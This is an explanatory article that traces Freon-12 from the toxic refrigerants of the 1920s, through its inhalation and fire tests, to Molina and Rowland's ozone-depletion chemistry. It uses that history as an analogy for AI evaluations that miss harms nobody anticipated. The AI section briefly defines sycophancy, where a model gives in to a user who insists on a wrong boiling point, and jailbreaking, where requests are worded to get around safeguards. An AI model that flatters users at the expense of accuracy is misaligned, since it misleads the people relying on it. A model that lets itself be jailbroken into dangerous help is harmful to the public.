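# CFC refrigerants, the ozone layer and the harms that AI evaluations do not test for

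## What are CFC refrigerants, the ozone layer and AI evaluation batteries?

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that refrigerators and air conditioners used as cooling fluids for half a century. The best known, CFC-12, went on sale in the early 1930s as Freon-12. General Motors had picked it because it was neither poisonous nor flammable, as the safety tests of the time correctly showed. For decades the gas escaped from machines and spray cans and rose into the upper atmosphere. There, it and related chemicals thinned the ozone layer, which shields living things from the Sun's ultraviolet light, an effect nobody had tested for. Companies that build artificial intelligence now run safety tests on their products, but a product could in principle pass every test and still do a kind of harm that no tester had looked for.

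### Moving heat with a boiling liquid

A refrigerator moves heat from the food compartment into the kitchen using a fluid that repeatedly boils and condenses. A liquid absorbs a good deal of heat when it boils, and the vapour releases that heat when it condenses. Lowering the pressure lowers the temperature at which the liquid boils.

The fluid, or refrigerant, runs at low pressure through a coil of pipe inside the cabinet, where it boils below the freezing point of water and draws heat from the food. A compressor sucks the vapour away and squeezes it, which makes it hotter than the room. The hot vapour then flows through a second coil outside the cabinet, where it loses heat to the kitchen air and turns back into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve to the low-pressure side, where the sudden drop in pressure chills it and it begins to boil again. The kitchen gains the heat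 from the food plus the energy that the compressor's motor has used.

The same fluid can circulate for years if the pipes don't leak. On the warm side, however, it is usually at several times atmospheric pressure, so it escapes into the room if a pipe cracks or a seal wears out. Leaking water would do little harm, but water boils at 100 °C and would need a near vacuum to boil in a freezer. Few cheap substances boil in the right range, and most of those used in the 1920s were unpleasant to have in a kitchen.

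### The refrigerants of the 1920s

About 500,000 household refrigerating machines were running in the United States at the time of the 1927 textbook *Household Refrigeration*, and more than three quarters of them used sulphur dioxide. Sulphur dioxide does not burn, but it is a choking poison that forms an acid on contact with moisture, including in the lungs. Its only advantage in a leak was that the smell drove people out of the room.

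Ammonia, the usual choice for large machines in shops and factories, is also pungent and poisonous, and it can burn. Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn’t Trying To Kill You* collects newspaper reports of leaks. In June 1920 a valve blew off a butcher's ice machine in a cellar, and firemen had to carry several tenants from the upper floors of the four-storey building. In 1928 firemen needed gas masks to enter a packing plant that had filled with ammonia.

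Methyl chloride suited small machines and had almost no smell. The lack of smell helped sell it, but also meant that a flammable and poisonous gas could fill a room with little warning. One Cincinnati dealer advertised it in 1923 as "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous". Time magazine, reporting that news of two deaths in Connecticut had upset refrigerator makers, called it a wholly safe refrigerant, citing long experiment in American laboratories and 25 years' use in the French Navy. In April 1928, the MP Geoffrey Peto asked in the British Parliament whether anyone was inspecting small refrigerators for the poisonous gases in them. The Minister of Health, Neville Chamberlain, replied that he knew of no danger to health from the machines (Hansard, 1928).

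Reports of a string of deaths in Chicago followed in August 1929. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929), in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, noted that toxicology textbooks either mentioned methyl chloride briefly or left out its toxic properties, because poisonings had been so rare. They became less rare once household refrigerators brought the gas into people's homes. Three US government agencies responded with a statement that serious accidents were few compared with the number of machines in use. That was fair for refrigerators as a whole, but less reassuring for owners of methyl chloride machines, since most of the refrigerators counted used sulphur dioxide.

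The 1929 Cleveland hospital disaster does not belong in the history of CFC refrigerants. Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster* and Cleveland Clinic Magazine's *Grief Would Be Defeat* both trace the 123 deaths to X-ray film, which gave off poisonous gases as it burned. They differ only on whether a light bulb or a leaking steam pipe heated the film. Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) instead attributes the disaster, in which more than 100 people died, to an explosion caused by a methyl chloride leak.

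The industry had good reason to want a better fluid even without Cleveland. In *Twice in a Lifetime*, a radio talk, Charles Kettering recalled the specification that General Motors drew up for one when he was its head of research. The gas had to be non-inflammable, non-toxic and non-irritating, and it should not be expensive. These requirements answered the complaints of the 1920s, as did the longer wish list in *Household Refrigeration*. That list also says the ideal refrigerant should have no affinity for constituents of the atmosphere, because after a leak it might otherwise react with air to form gases or acids that interfere with the running of the machine.

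### What CFCs are

The General Motors chemists chose dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), which has one carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. It boils at about −30 °C at atmospheric pressure, which is convenient for a refrigerator. Its chemical bonds are strong, so it hardly reacts with anything in a kitchen, even when someone inhales it or it is exposed to a flame.

The number in CFC-12 is a code for its chemical formula. The last digit is the number of fluorine atoms, and the digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one. A third digit, omitted when it is zero, is the number of carbon atoms minus one. Chlorine fills the remaining bonds. CFC-12 has two fluorines, no hydrogen and one carbon, so it has two chlorines. CFC-11 has one fluorine and three chlorines. The same code is used for the later replacements, some of which contain hydrogen or lack chlorine.

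When Sayers, Yant and colleagues studied the new gas in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (1930), it was intended for refrigerators and air conditioning. They noted that the public would be breathing the vapour of an organic fluorine compound for the first time, and they set out to study that exposure. Sales soon far exceeded those of the 1920s. According to Invention & Technology, Frigidaire and other makers that used the gas sold more than 8 million refrigerators within five years. After the Second World War, manufacturers also used CFCs in spray cans to push out paint or deodorant. Sprays came to put far more CFC into the air than cooling did, because a spray can releases all its gas by design, while a refrigerator keeps its gas until something breaks.

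### The ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule (O₃) instead of the usual two (O₂). About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, which extends from 10 to 15 kilometres above the ground to about 50, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's explainer *What is ozone, how is it formed, and where is it*. The ozone layer is the band of highest concentration, between about 15 and 35 kilometres, and it covers the whole globe. Even where ozone is most concentrated, there are only a few thousand ozone molecules for every billion molecules of air. If all the ozone in the atmosphere were brought down to the ground as a pure gas, it would form a sheet about three millimetres thick.

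Sunlight makes ozone in two steps:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

The first step splits an oxygen molecule into two single atoms. Each atom is highly reactive and soon joins another oxygen molecule to form ozone. Over the two steps, three molecules of oxygen become two of ozone.

Sunlight also breaks ozone apart:

O₃ + ultraviolet light → O₂ + O

This protects the ground because the ozone molecule absorbs the ultraviolet light. Little ozone is lost in the process, since the freed atom usually joins another oxygen molecule to make ozone again, and the net result is a little heat. The layer loses ozone when a single oxygen atom reacts with an ozone molecule to form two ordinary oxygen molecules, or when ozone reacts with other gases, including compounds of hydrogen, nitrogen, chlorine and bromine.

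The amount of ozone overhead thus depends on the balance between production and loss, like the water level in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Adding a gas that speeds up the losses lowers the level, even though sunlight continues to make ozone as before. Global ozone fell from the 1970s to the late 1990s as human activity raised the amount of reactive chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere.

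NOAA's *Why do we care about atmospheric ozone?* divides ultraviolet light into three kinds by wavelength, measured in nanometres (billionths of a metre). UV-C, the most dangerous, runs from 100 to 280 nanometres, and the ozone layer absorbs all of it. UV-A, from 315 to 400, mostly gets through and ages the skin. UV-B falls between the two. The layer absorbs most of it, but when ozone thins, the increase in ultraviolet light at the ground is mainly UV-B. More UV-B raises people's risk of skin cancer and cataracts and weakens their immune systems, whether or not they own a refrigerator or are near one. It also damages crops, single-celled organisms and life in water.

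### What an AI evaluation battery is

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to perform tasks such as answering questions, writing software or operating other programs. Its makers do not write out its behaviour line by line, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after its release. An evaluation battery is the full set of tests a model goes through around the time of its release.

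Some of the tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do. For example, a tester might give the model 200 programming exercises, run the code it writes and count how many of the programs work. A fixed set of tasks like this is called a benchmark, and testers can use it to compare models.

A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a tester might ask for the boiling point of water at sea level, get the right answer, and then insist that it is 90 °C. If the model agrees, this is a minor case of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy. Repeating the test with several hundred questions shows how often the model gives in.

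In a misuse test, the tester poses as a malicious user and asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The tester asks first openly and then under some disguise, for example as a scene in a novel, and records how often the model complies. Wording a request to get around a model's safeguards is called jailbreaking. An uplift study is a more expensive kind of misuse test, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it with, say, only an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model adds to what a would-be attacker could do without it.

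All of these tests begin with a harm that somebody has already described. Without the idea of sycophancy, no one would think to test a model by contradicting its correct answer. Kettering's specification also came from a list of known troubles. A refrigerant has only a handful of uses, so its troubles are much easier to list than those of a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues call settings with a very large set of possible situations "open-ended domains", and observe that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system there.

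### Three ways a harm escapes a test

An anticipated harm is one that the designers of a test had in mind, and a competent test will usually catch it. Harms get past tests for different reasons, and the reason determines what would have helped.

Tests leave out an unimagined harm because nobody has thought of it. Suppose a window maker tests a new double-glazed pane for draughts, breakage and heat loss, and the pane passes. On a bright afternoon, a slight bow in the glass focuses reflected sunlight on the house next door and softens its plastic cladding. If nobody had thought to ask where the reflection would go, repeating the existing tests more carefully would not have revealed the problem.

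An untested harm is one that somebody had already described but the testers left out. For example, a café has its staff taste a new cake and checks that it keeps for three days, but doesn't check it for traces of nuts, even though nut allergies are well known. The café may have been unaware of the risk, lacked the money to test for it, or assumed that the supplier had checked. Wider reading or a larger budget would have been enough to catch the problem, because nobody had to imagine a new kind of harm.

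A mismeasured harm is one for which a test existed but gave false reassurance. For example, the test button on many smoke alarms sounds the horn, which shows that the battery has charge but not that smoke can reach the sensor. Someone who presses the button every month may still have an alarm that is blocked by paint. Such a test can be worse than no test, because a pass discourages people from looking again.

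A harm counts as untested rather than unimagined if anyone had described it before, even if the testers never came across the description. The danger of methyl chloride was therefore not unimagined, since Kegel and colleagues noted that a researcher named Eulenberg had reported its toxic action on pigeons in 1876, half a century before the deaths in Chicago. Whether the harm was untested or mismeasured depends on what engineers did in the laboratories that had supposedly proved the gas safe. It was untested if they only ran compressors and looked for corrosion, and mismeasured if they had animals breathe the gas and saw nothing wrong. A customer who read "non-poisonous" in a newspaper advertisement could not tell which they had done.

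## What did the safety tests of Freon-12 measure?

The tests of Freon-12 measured how breathing the gas for minutes, hours or weeks affected animals, and whether the gas burns. The first test used one guinea pig under a glass jar. Later tests used dogs, monkeys and many more guinea pigs, at concentrations well above any that a leaking refrigerator could produce.

### How General Motors came to fluorine

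Frigidaire, the refrigerator division of General Motors, used sulphur dioxide as the refrigerant in its machines. According to EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas*, Kettering sent Frigidaire's chief engineer, Lester Keilholtz, to ask Thomas Midgley for a better one. Midgley was a mechanical engineer who had taught himself chemistry, and he had already helped discover that a lead compound stops petrol engines from knocking. He worked on the refrigerant with the chemists Albert Henne and Robert McNary.

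The chemists started with the published literature, where an error led them to consider fluorine. A reference work gave the boiling point of carbon tetrafluoride, which has one carbon atom and four fluorines, as −15 °C, which would have suited a refrigerator. Other papers gave the correct figure, about −128 °C, which is far too cold. Carbon tetrachloride, which has four chlorines instead, boils at 77 °C, so a molecule with some of each ought to boil somewhere in between. Using data from the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts, the chemists calculated that two chlorines and two fluorines would be about right.

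Midgley carried a copy of the periodic table everywhere and gave it much of the credit. According to Kettering's *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr*, the table led him to fluorine despite warnings about its hazards.

To make the gas, the chemists replaced two chlorine atoms in carbon tetrachloride with fluorine from antimony trifluoride. Midgley later described his few bottles of antimony trifluoride as probably the entire American supply, according to Salem Press. In a radio talk reproduced by Today in Science History, Kettering recalled that a physician watched the guinea pig breathe gas made from one of five bottles and was surprised that it did not gasp and die. Gas made from the other four was deadly. *CFC development* (Hamilton, 1997) explains that those bottles held a salt with water in its crystals, which caused phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, to form. The chemists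 found they could wash the phosgene out.

An inhalation test measures the effects of everything in the jar, including any impurities. Kettering thought that if the researchers had used any of the other bottles first, the guinea pig would have died and the research would probably have ended.

Histories date this work to 1928 or early 1930, and 1928 looks more likely. By May 1930 the Bureau of Mines was reporting its own animal experiments, and another laboratory had already made a preliminary investigation, which is a lot to fit into four months. Midgley's papers do not make the date obvious, as Hamilton notes. Most people infer 1930 because Midgley and Henne published their results that year and Midgley wrote that the search took only three days, but the publication date only shows that the work was finished by then.

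### The Bureau of Mines study

The US Bureau of Mines studied dangerous gases as part of its work on industrial safety. Sayers and colleagues acknowledged in their report that Midgley, the inventor of the new refrigerant, suggested that the Bureau investigate it, arranged for Frigidaire to cooperate and gave advice during the experiments. Later toxicologists also found that the gas has low toxicity. Without their findings, Midgley's involvement would be a good reason to distrust the Bureau's results.

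Dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs breathed air containing 20% Freon-12 for seven or eight hours a day. According to the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM, the dogs and monkeys trembled, staggered, drooled, and had watery eyes and trouble breathing, but the experimenters found no changes in their tissues under the microscope. The National Research Council's *Freon 12*, a review of safe limits for submarine crews, lists what appears to be the same work, with exposures lasting from 3.5 to 56 days and some deaths. So Freon-12 did disturb the nervous system, though at an extremely high concentration.

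The developers selected the compound for commercial use before the study was finished. Sayers and colleagues wrote that the developers based this choice on the study's results so far and the other laboratory's preliminary work. The researchers were still measuring how long animals survive at different lethal concentrations and studying how people respond to concentrations in the safe range.

### The Underwriters' Laboratories classes

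Underwriters' Laboratories, a Chicago organisation that tested products for fire insurers, compared Freon-12 with the refrigerants already on sale. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity and Biological Action* (Clayton, 1967) describes the method. The testers put 12 guinea pigs in a chamber with a fixed concentration of the gas. They took out three at a time, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, if the animals were still alive. Over the next two to ten days they watched the survivors or examined their organs. They repeated this with new animals at other concentrations.

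Studies of this kind between 1931 and 1941 produced a scale on which a higher number means a less poisonous gas:

| Class | Result in guinea pigs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1% for 5 minutes | Sulphur dioxide |
| 2 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1% for 30 minutes | Ammonia, methyl bromide |
| 3 | Death or serious injury at 2–2.5% for 1 hour | Carbon tetrachloride, chloroform |
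| 4 | Death or serious injury at 2–2.5% for 2 hours | Methyl chloride |
| 4–5, 5a, 5b | Between classes 4 and 6, with no exact definition | CFC-11, carbon dioxide, propane |
| 6 | No injury at 20% for 2 hours | CFC-12, CFC-114 |

A Class 6 gas could have effects as long as it caused no injury. Garcia's *Dichlorodifluoromethane (Freon 12)* gives the detailed results from the Underwriters' 1933 report. Guinea pigs showed no effects after two hours at a concentration of 5.1%. At 19.3% they made slight retching movements within half an hour, and with longer exposure they trembled slightly. At around 30% they could not stand. All appeared to recover within a day.

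These figures suggested that a leaking refrigerator was unlikely to poison anyone. Suppose a machine leaks a kilogram of CFC-12 all at once into a sealed kitchen of 30 cubic metres. The leak would produce about 0.2 cubic metres of gas, or about 0.7% of the air in the room. Since the gas is four times as heavy as air, it might collect near the floor, but even if all of it stayed in the bottom seventh of the room, the concentration there would be under 5%. A kilogram of sulphur dioxide in the same kitchen would make up about 1.3% of the air, more than enough to kill or seriously injure a guinea pig within five minutes.

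Experience with Freon-12 supported the test results. The National Research Council found no published report of anyone dying or being otherwise harmed from accidentally breathing it. In one group of 539 refrigeration workers who had handled Freon-12 and other CFCs, 18 died during the study period, fewer than the expected 26.

### Fire

Midgley presented the gas to the American Chemical Society in April 1930. There he filled his lungs with the vapour and breathed it out gently over a burning candle, which went out. (EBSCO places this at a prize ceremony in 1937, but Kettering's memoir connects it with the first account of the research.) The demonstration was good salesmanship but weak evidence, since it involved one man and one breath. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, an article in the Journal of the Society of Cosmetic Chemists, remarks that it fortunately set no precedent for toxicity experiments.

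The candle test gave the right result for flammability, at least. Researchers at the Bureau of Mines found that the gas was very efficient at extinguishing methane flames, and Jones and Scott (1946) then tested it on propane and butane flames in *RI 3908 Extinction of Propane & Butane Flames by Dichlorodifluromethane*. In this respect, it was a great improvement on methyl chloride, a refrigerant that could fuel a fire.

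However, a gas that does not burn can still break up in a flame. When Freon-12 passes through a hot enough flame, some of it turns into hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride, both corrosive, and a little phosgene, the poison that had spoiled four of Midgley's five bottles. Neither the candle test nor the tests in which guinea pigs breathed the intact gas could reveal this danger.

Freon's safety was disputed at the time. In 1932 the New York fire department held a hearing on rules for the gas. Williams and Kenlon (1932) answered the manufacturer's case in *In the matter of the hearing relative to proposed classification*, with what they called "the whole truth as to the hazards". Williams was not neutral either, since he was a consulting engineer for Servel, a rival refrigerator maker.

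### The heart

The breathing tests did miss a harmful effect. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati who had helped to plan the Bureau of Mines study, later had a few volunteers breathe the gas. At 11%, one volunteer developed an irregular heartbeat and amnesia within about ten minutes, though guinea pigs had survived nearly twice that concentration for two hours without injury. This was only one person, and Kehoe's 1943 report remained unpublished. In 1945 an industrial hygienist named Cook proposed the first limits for such gases in workplace air, and *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* gives his figure for Freon-12 as 10%. Hygienists later lowered the limit to 0.1%. They were applying a general rule that a well-run factory should keep any vapour below that level, rather than responding to new evidence of toxicity.

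Experiments on dogs in the early 1970s helped explain the irregular heartbeat. The gas makes the heart oversensitive to adrenaline, the hormone the body releases during fright or exercise. The National Research Council describes work in which 12 dogs breathed air containing 5% Freon-12 and were injected with adrenaline. Five of them developed irregular heartbeats. (Garcia gives a concentration ten times lower for the same experiments.) The dose of adrenaline was about ten times what a dog's own body would supply. Dogs that ran on a treadmill instead of being injected were affected only at around 10% Freon-12.

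The Underwriters tested Freon-12 on guinea pigs. According to the National Research Council, guinea pigs are the species most resistant to these effects on the heart and circulation, while dogs and monkeys are among the most sensitive. The Bureau of Mines had already seen species differ widely in their response to a related gas, now called CFC-114. *RI 3185 Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane* (Yant, 1932) reported experiments that included dogs and guinea pigs breathing it at 20%. Clayton records that the guinea pigs had convulsions but survived, whereas the dogs died. Those exposures lasted eight hours a day for several days, much longer than the Underwriters' two hours. Still, both gases are in class 6, so a buyer who saw only the class number would not have learned that CFC-114 had killed every dog exposed to it at that concentration.

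The tests therefore mismeasured the harm to the heart. Testers had checked whether inhaling large amounts of the gas was dangerous, but the results from guinea pigs understated the danger. The error made little difference in a kitchen, where a leak would produce a concentration of less than 1%. It mattered more once manufacturers put CFCs in spray cans and some people began to inhale the contents on purpose, a use that nobody designing a refrigerator test in 1930 had in mind. National Academies Press' *Fluorocarbon 12* describes 34 sudden deaths from deliberate inhalation of various products, reported by the medical examiner in Dallas. Fluorocarbons were involved in 16 of them, and the victims' average age was 18.

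### One room for a few hours

Clayton explains that the early tests were meant to assess the brief exposure of a householder, a refrigerator repairman or a firefighter. Each would be in the same room as the machine, breathing whatever had just come out of it. The testers therefore varied the concentration of the gas and the time an animal spent in it, which are the right quantities for judging a leak.

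They provide less evidence about the effects of breathing a little of the gas for years. In 1967 Prendergast and colleagues kept five species in air with about 0.08% Freon-12 around the clock for 90 days, and found liver damage in the guinea pigs but not in the others. Two-year exposures of rats, published in 1988, showed no sign that the gas causes cancer, although Garcia thinks the highest dose may have been too low to settle the question. The long-term results were mostly reassuring too, but some were published more than half a century after the first refrigerators.

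Inhalation tests, whether short or long, don't account for how much gas the industry makes, because the guinea pigs respond only to the air around them. Midgley's team first made a few grams of Freon-12, and production peaked at 473,000 tons in 1974, according to EBSCO. Freon-12 would be in class 6 at either amount.

The experimenters also did not need to follow the gas once it had left the chamber. The body hardly alters Freon-12. In a later experiment, dogs that inhaled it breathed out essentially all of it, unchanged, within an hour. This stability is one reason the gas has such low toxicity. It also means that when a householder opens a window as a precaution after a leak, the gas goes outdoors intact. The danger in the kitchen is then over, but nobody had tested what happens to the gas after that.

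## How did a gas that passed those tests destroy ozone?

Freon-12 harmed the ozone layer because almost nothing near the ground breaks it down. Gas that leaked from a refrigerator stayed intact for decades, until moving air carried it 20 to 40 kilometres up. There, ultraviolet light split off its chlorine, which destroyed ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this argument in June 1974. They had little to rely on except laboratory data and calculation. According to Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, Rowland recalled that no measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere had been published at the time.

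### Nothing to remove it

Molina and Rowland asked what happens to a CFC after it escapes. They considered each of the processes that clean the lower atmosphere.

Rain washes out gases that dissolve in water, but CFC-11 and CFC-12 hardly dissolve. The sea was therefore unlikely to absorb much of them either, and the few measurements available suggested that the surface water was already in balance with the air. Molina and Rowland also thought living things were unlikely to consume the gases quickly, since CFCs hardly occur in nature, though they had little data on this.

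Many other gases react with hydroxyl (OH), a fragment of a water molecule that forms in tiny amounts in sunlit air. Hydroxyl usually pulls a hydrogen atom off the other molecule, but CFCs contain no hydrogen, and pulling off a chlorine atom would take far too much energy. Sunlight can also break molecules directly, but CFCs do not absorb the wavelengths that reach the lower air, which are those above about 290 nanometres.

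Any such list could be incomplete, so Molina and Rowland also estimated how long the gases last from the amounts in the air. Other researchers had found about ten parts of CFC-12 and six parts of CFC-11 in every hundred billion parts of air, which roughly matched everything the industry had ever made. These figures alone implied that CFC-12 lasts more than 30 years on average and CFC-11 more than ten. Even if somebody later discovered another way for the gases to disappear, a good deal would still reach the stratosphere.

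CFC-12 is much heavier than air, but winds mix the air so thoroughly that heavy and light molecules travel together, which keeps the gas from settling near the ground. Solomon (1999) notes in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that CFC levels in the southern hemisphere lag those in the north, where most emissions occur, by only about a year.

The trip upwards takes longer. Air rises into the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks again, a circuit of about five years. Only about a tenth of the lower atmosphere's mass passes through the upper stratosphere in that time. Most of the CFC-11 in that tenth breaks down, and the rest remains for later circuits. It takes about ten circuits to destroy most of a release, so CFC-11 has a lifetime of about 50 years.

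Volcanoes and sea spray also put chlorine into the air, but mostly as salt or hydrogen chloride, which dissolve in rain, so CFCs supply more of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Solomon cites measurements from 1992 of the air entering the stratosphere, in which CFCs contributed about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, hydrogen chloride 0.1 to 0.2, and methyl chloride, which has natural sources, 0.5 to 0.6.

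### What one chlorine atom does

CFCs absorb ultraviolet light strongly only at short wavelengths. The light that splits them is mainly between 175 and 220 nanometres, which falls between the wavelengths that oxygen absorbs most strongly and those that ozone does. Very little of this light passes through the ozone layer, so a CFC molecule has to rise into the layer before the light can split it. At Molina and Rowland's estimated rates, a CFC-12 molecule would last about a year if it stayed at 30 kilometres and about a century if it stayed at 20. CFC-11 breaks up ten times faster.

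The light knocks one chlorine atom off the molecule. The fragment left behind then reacts with oxygen and probably gives up another chlorine, so a molecule of CFC-12 releases both of the chlorines it has. A free chlorine atom reacts with ozone as follows:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, the chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide loses that oxygen to a free oxygen atom and becomes a chlorine atom again. Chemists call this a catalytic cycle because the chlorine destroys ozone without being used up. Each cycle removes an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom that would otherwise probably have formed more ozone.

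The overall result, O + O₃ → 2O₂, is the same as when ozone reacts naturally with single oxygen atoms, but chlorine makes it happen much faster. Nitrogen oxides, which occur naturally in the stratosphere, destroy ozone through a similar cycle. Molina and Rowland noted, however, that the slow step is six times faster with chlorine monoxide than with nitrogen dioxide.

The cycle stops when the chlorine atom takes a hydrogen atom from methane instead of reacting with ozone, and becomes hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. This is rare because, at stratospheric temperatures, chlorine reacts with methane about a thousand times less readily than with ozone, and in places ozone is also more plentiful. According to Lubkin, a chlorine atom can therefore destroy about 1,000 ozone molecules before it turns into hydrogen chloride.

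Forming hydrogen chloride only pauses the destruction, because hydroxyl can take the hydrogen back and free the chlorine again. LibreTexts' *Ozone Depletion* puts the total at over 100,000 ozone molecules destroyed before the chlorine atom leaves the stratosphere. The two figures are compatible if a typical atom goes through roughly a hundred runs, though both are rough. The process ends when slowly sinking air carries the hydrogen chloride into the lower atmosphere, where it dissolves in rain and falls to the ground.

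Because of this multiplication, an industry could affect something as large as the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland calculated that production at the 1972 rate would eventually release 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimetre of the Earth's surface. Scientists worried about supersonic aircraft had already estimated that adding nitrogen oxides to the stratosphere at the same rate would reduce ozone by 6%.

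### How the gas builds up

In 1972 the world produced about 0.3 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 0.5 million tonnes of CFC-12, and output was rising. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere, depending mainly on how fast air mixes upwards. They expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the levels at the time, even if production stopped growing.

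That forecast follows from simple accounting. The air then held about five years' worth of output. If a gas lasts 150 years on average, it accumulates until the air holds 150 years' worth, which is 30 times as much. The general rule is that the amount in the air changes by what goes in minus what breaks down:

dB/dt = E − B/τ

Here B is the amount of gas in the air, E is the yearly emissions and τ (tau) is the atmospheric lifetime, the average time the gas stays in the air. With a lifetime of 100 years, a hundredth of the gas in the air breaks down each year.

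Suppose that E is 0.5 million tonnes, about the 1972 output of CFC-12, and that τ is 100 years, which is within Molina and Rowland's range. Starting from clean air, the amount after t years is

B = Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) = 50 × (1 − e^(−t/100)) million tonnes.

| Years of emissions | Total emitted (million tonnes) | Still in the air (million tonnes) | Breaking down each year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
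| 10 | 5 | 4.8 | 0.05 |
| 44 | 22 | 18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50 | 32 | 0.32 |
| 200 | 100 | 43 | 0.43 |

The amount rises toward 50 million tonnes, the level at which as much breaks down each year as is emitted. After 44 years, the time between 1930 and 1974, it is about 18 million tonnes and still rising. If emissions then stop completely, it takes τ × ln 2, or about 69 years, to halve.

The example gets the pace right but not the history. Real production started small and was still growing in 1974, so most of the gas in the air was recent. Five years' output of CFC-12 was 2.5 million tonnes, about a seventh of the 18 million in the example. The equation also treats gas as if it escaped in the year it was made, which is nearly true of a spray can but not of a sealed refrigerator. And it treats the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box, but CFCs take years to reach the height where they break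 down, so the damage lags behind the emissions. Lubkin reports calculations in which ozone kept falling for ten years or more after the last release.

The decline has been slow in practice too. A 1987 treaty led countries to cut production drastically. Yet the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reported in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had fallen by only about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the damage appeared. In the example, the amount would fall by 22% in 25 years. The real mixture should fall somewhat more because it includes gases that disappear faster than CFC-12.

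None of this could have shown up in a guinea pig chamber. Two hours is less than one 400,000th of a century, and even a longer test would not have helped, because the chamber had no short-wave ultraviolet light to break up the gas. A different kind of test might have helped. Molina and Rowland's laboratory measurements of how strongly CFCs absorb ultraviolet light did not require years. But such measurements can show only that the gas would break up if it reached the stratosphere. To know whether it gets there, and how much of it, one also needs to know what happens to it in the open air and how much the industry sells.

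### Safe in a room because it is stable

The breathing and fire tests both favoured a stable gas, and the same stability lets CFC-12 survive the lower atmosphere. By choosing a gas that would pass the tests, General Motors also chose one that would reach the ozone layer.

Hydrogen atoms make a molecule like this easier to burn, and they are also what hydroxyl attacks. Methyl chloride, which has three hydrogens, is flammable and fairly short-lived in the air. When chemists replace every hydrogen with chlorine or fluorine, they remove the fire risk, but they also unintentionally remove the main process that would have cleared the gas from the air.

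A gas can be safe to breathe and also harmless to ozone. Nitrogen, which makes up nearly four fifths of the air we breathe, is extremely stable but contains no chlorine. Carbon tetrafluoride, the gas whose misprinted boiling point helped lead Midgley's team to fluorine, is even more durable than CFC-12 and also has no chlorine. Its fluorine does no damage because fluorine atoms quickly form hydrogen fluoride, and Solomon explains that this molecule is so tightly bound that the fluorine never gets free again. Several hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain hydrogen, fluorine and carbon, are about as safe to breathe as CFC-12, and they do not deplete ozone, according to the Scientific Assessment Panel of the Montreal Protocol in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022).

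Gases that contain chlorine but break down quickly are a closer test. *Fate of Chloromethanes in the Atmospheric Environment* explains that hydroxyl readily attacks chlorine compounds that contain hydrogen, so little of their chlorine reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22, a refrigerant already in wide use by 1975, has one hydrogen, one chlorine and two fluorines. It is not very toxic and does not readily burn. The Scientific Assessment Panel says that gases of this type do considerably less damage than CFCs. A little reactivity is therefore enough to greatly shorten a gas's life in the air without making it dangerous in a kitchen.

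Some gases that fail the breathing test also destroy ozone. The Underwriters put carbon tetrachloride, a solvent, in class 3, far more poisonous than CFC-12. It has no hydrogen and lasts long enough in the air to reach the stratosphere. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, estimate that it supplied about 69% of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine that people had added to the upper stratosphere by 1950, and still more than half in 1960. They simulated the atmosphere of the time and found that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected the resulting ozone loss as early as 1957, before CFCs were common. A ban on all poisonous refrigerants and solvents, made for reasons unrelated to ozone, would have prevented this early damage.

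The harm therefore required both chlorine and a long atmospheric lifetime. The breathing and fire tests selected for the long lifetime. The chlorine came from the need for a convenient boiling point, which Midgley's team got by combining chlorine and fluorine in one molecule. Given a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, a stricter fire test would, if anything, have increased the harm by ruling out the versions with a little hydrogen.

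### A forecast of a few per cent

Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper did not estimate how much ozone would be lost in total. Soon afterwards Rowland predicted a loss of 7 to 13% if emissions continued at the 1972 rate, and Lubkin reports that other groups calculated about 7% or more. The forecasts changed as chemists remeasured the reactions. A new value for the reaction that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride raised the predicted loss by a factor of about 1.4, and then new values for two other reactions roughly halved it. By 1982, as *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts, the US National Academy of Sciences expected an eventual loss of 5 to 7% if production stayed at 1977 levels.

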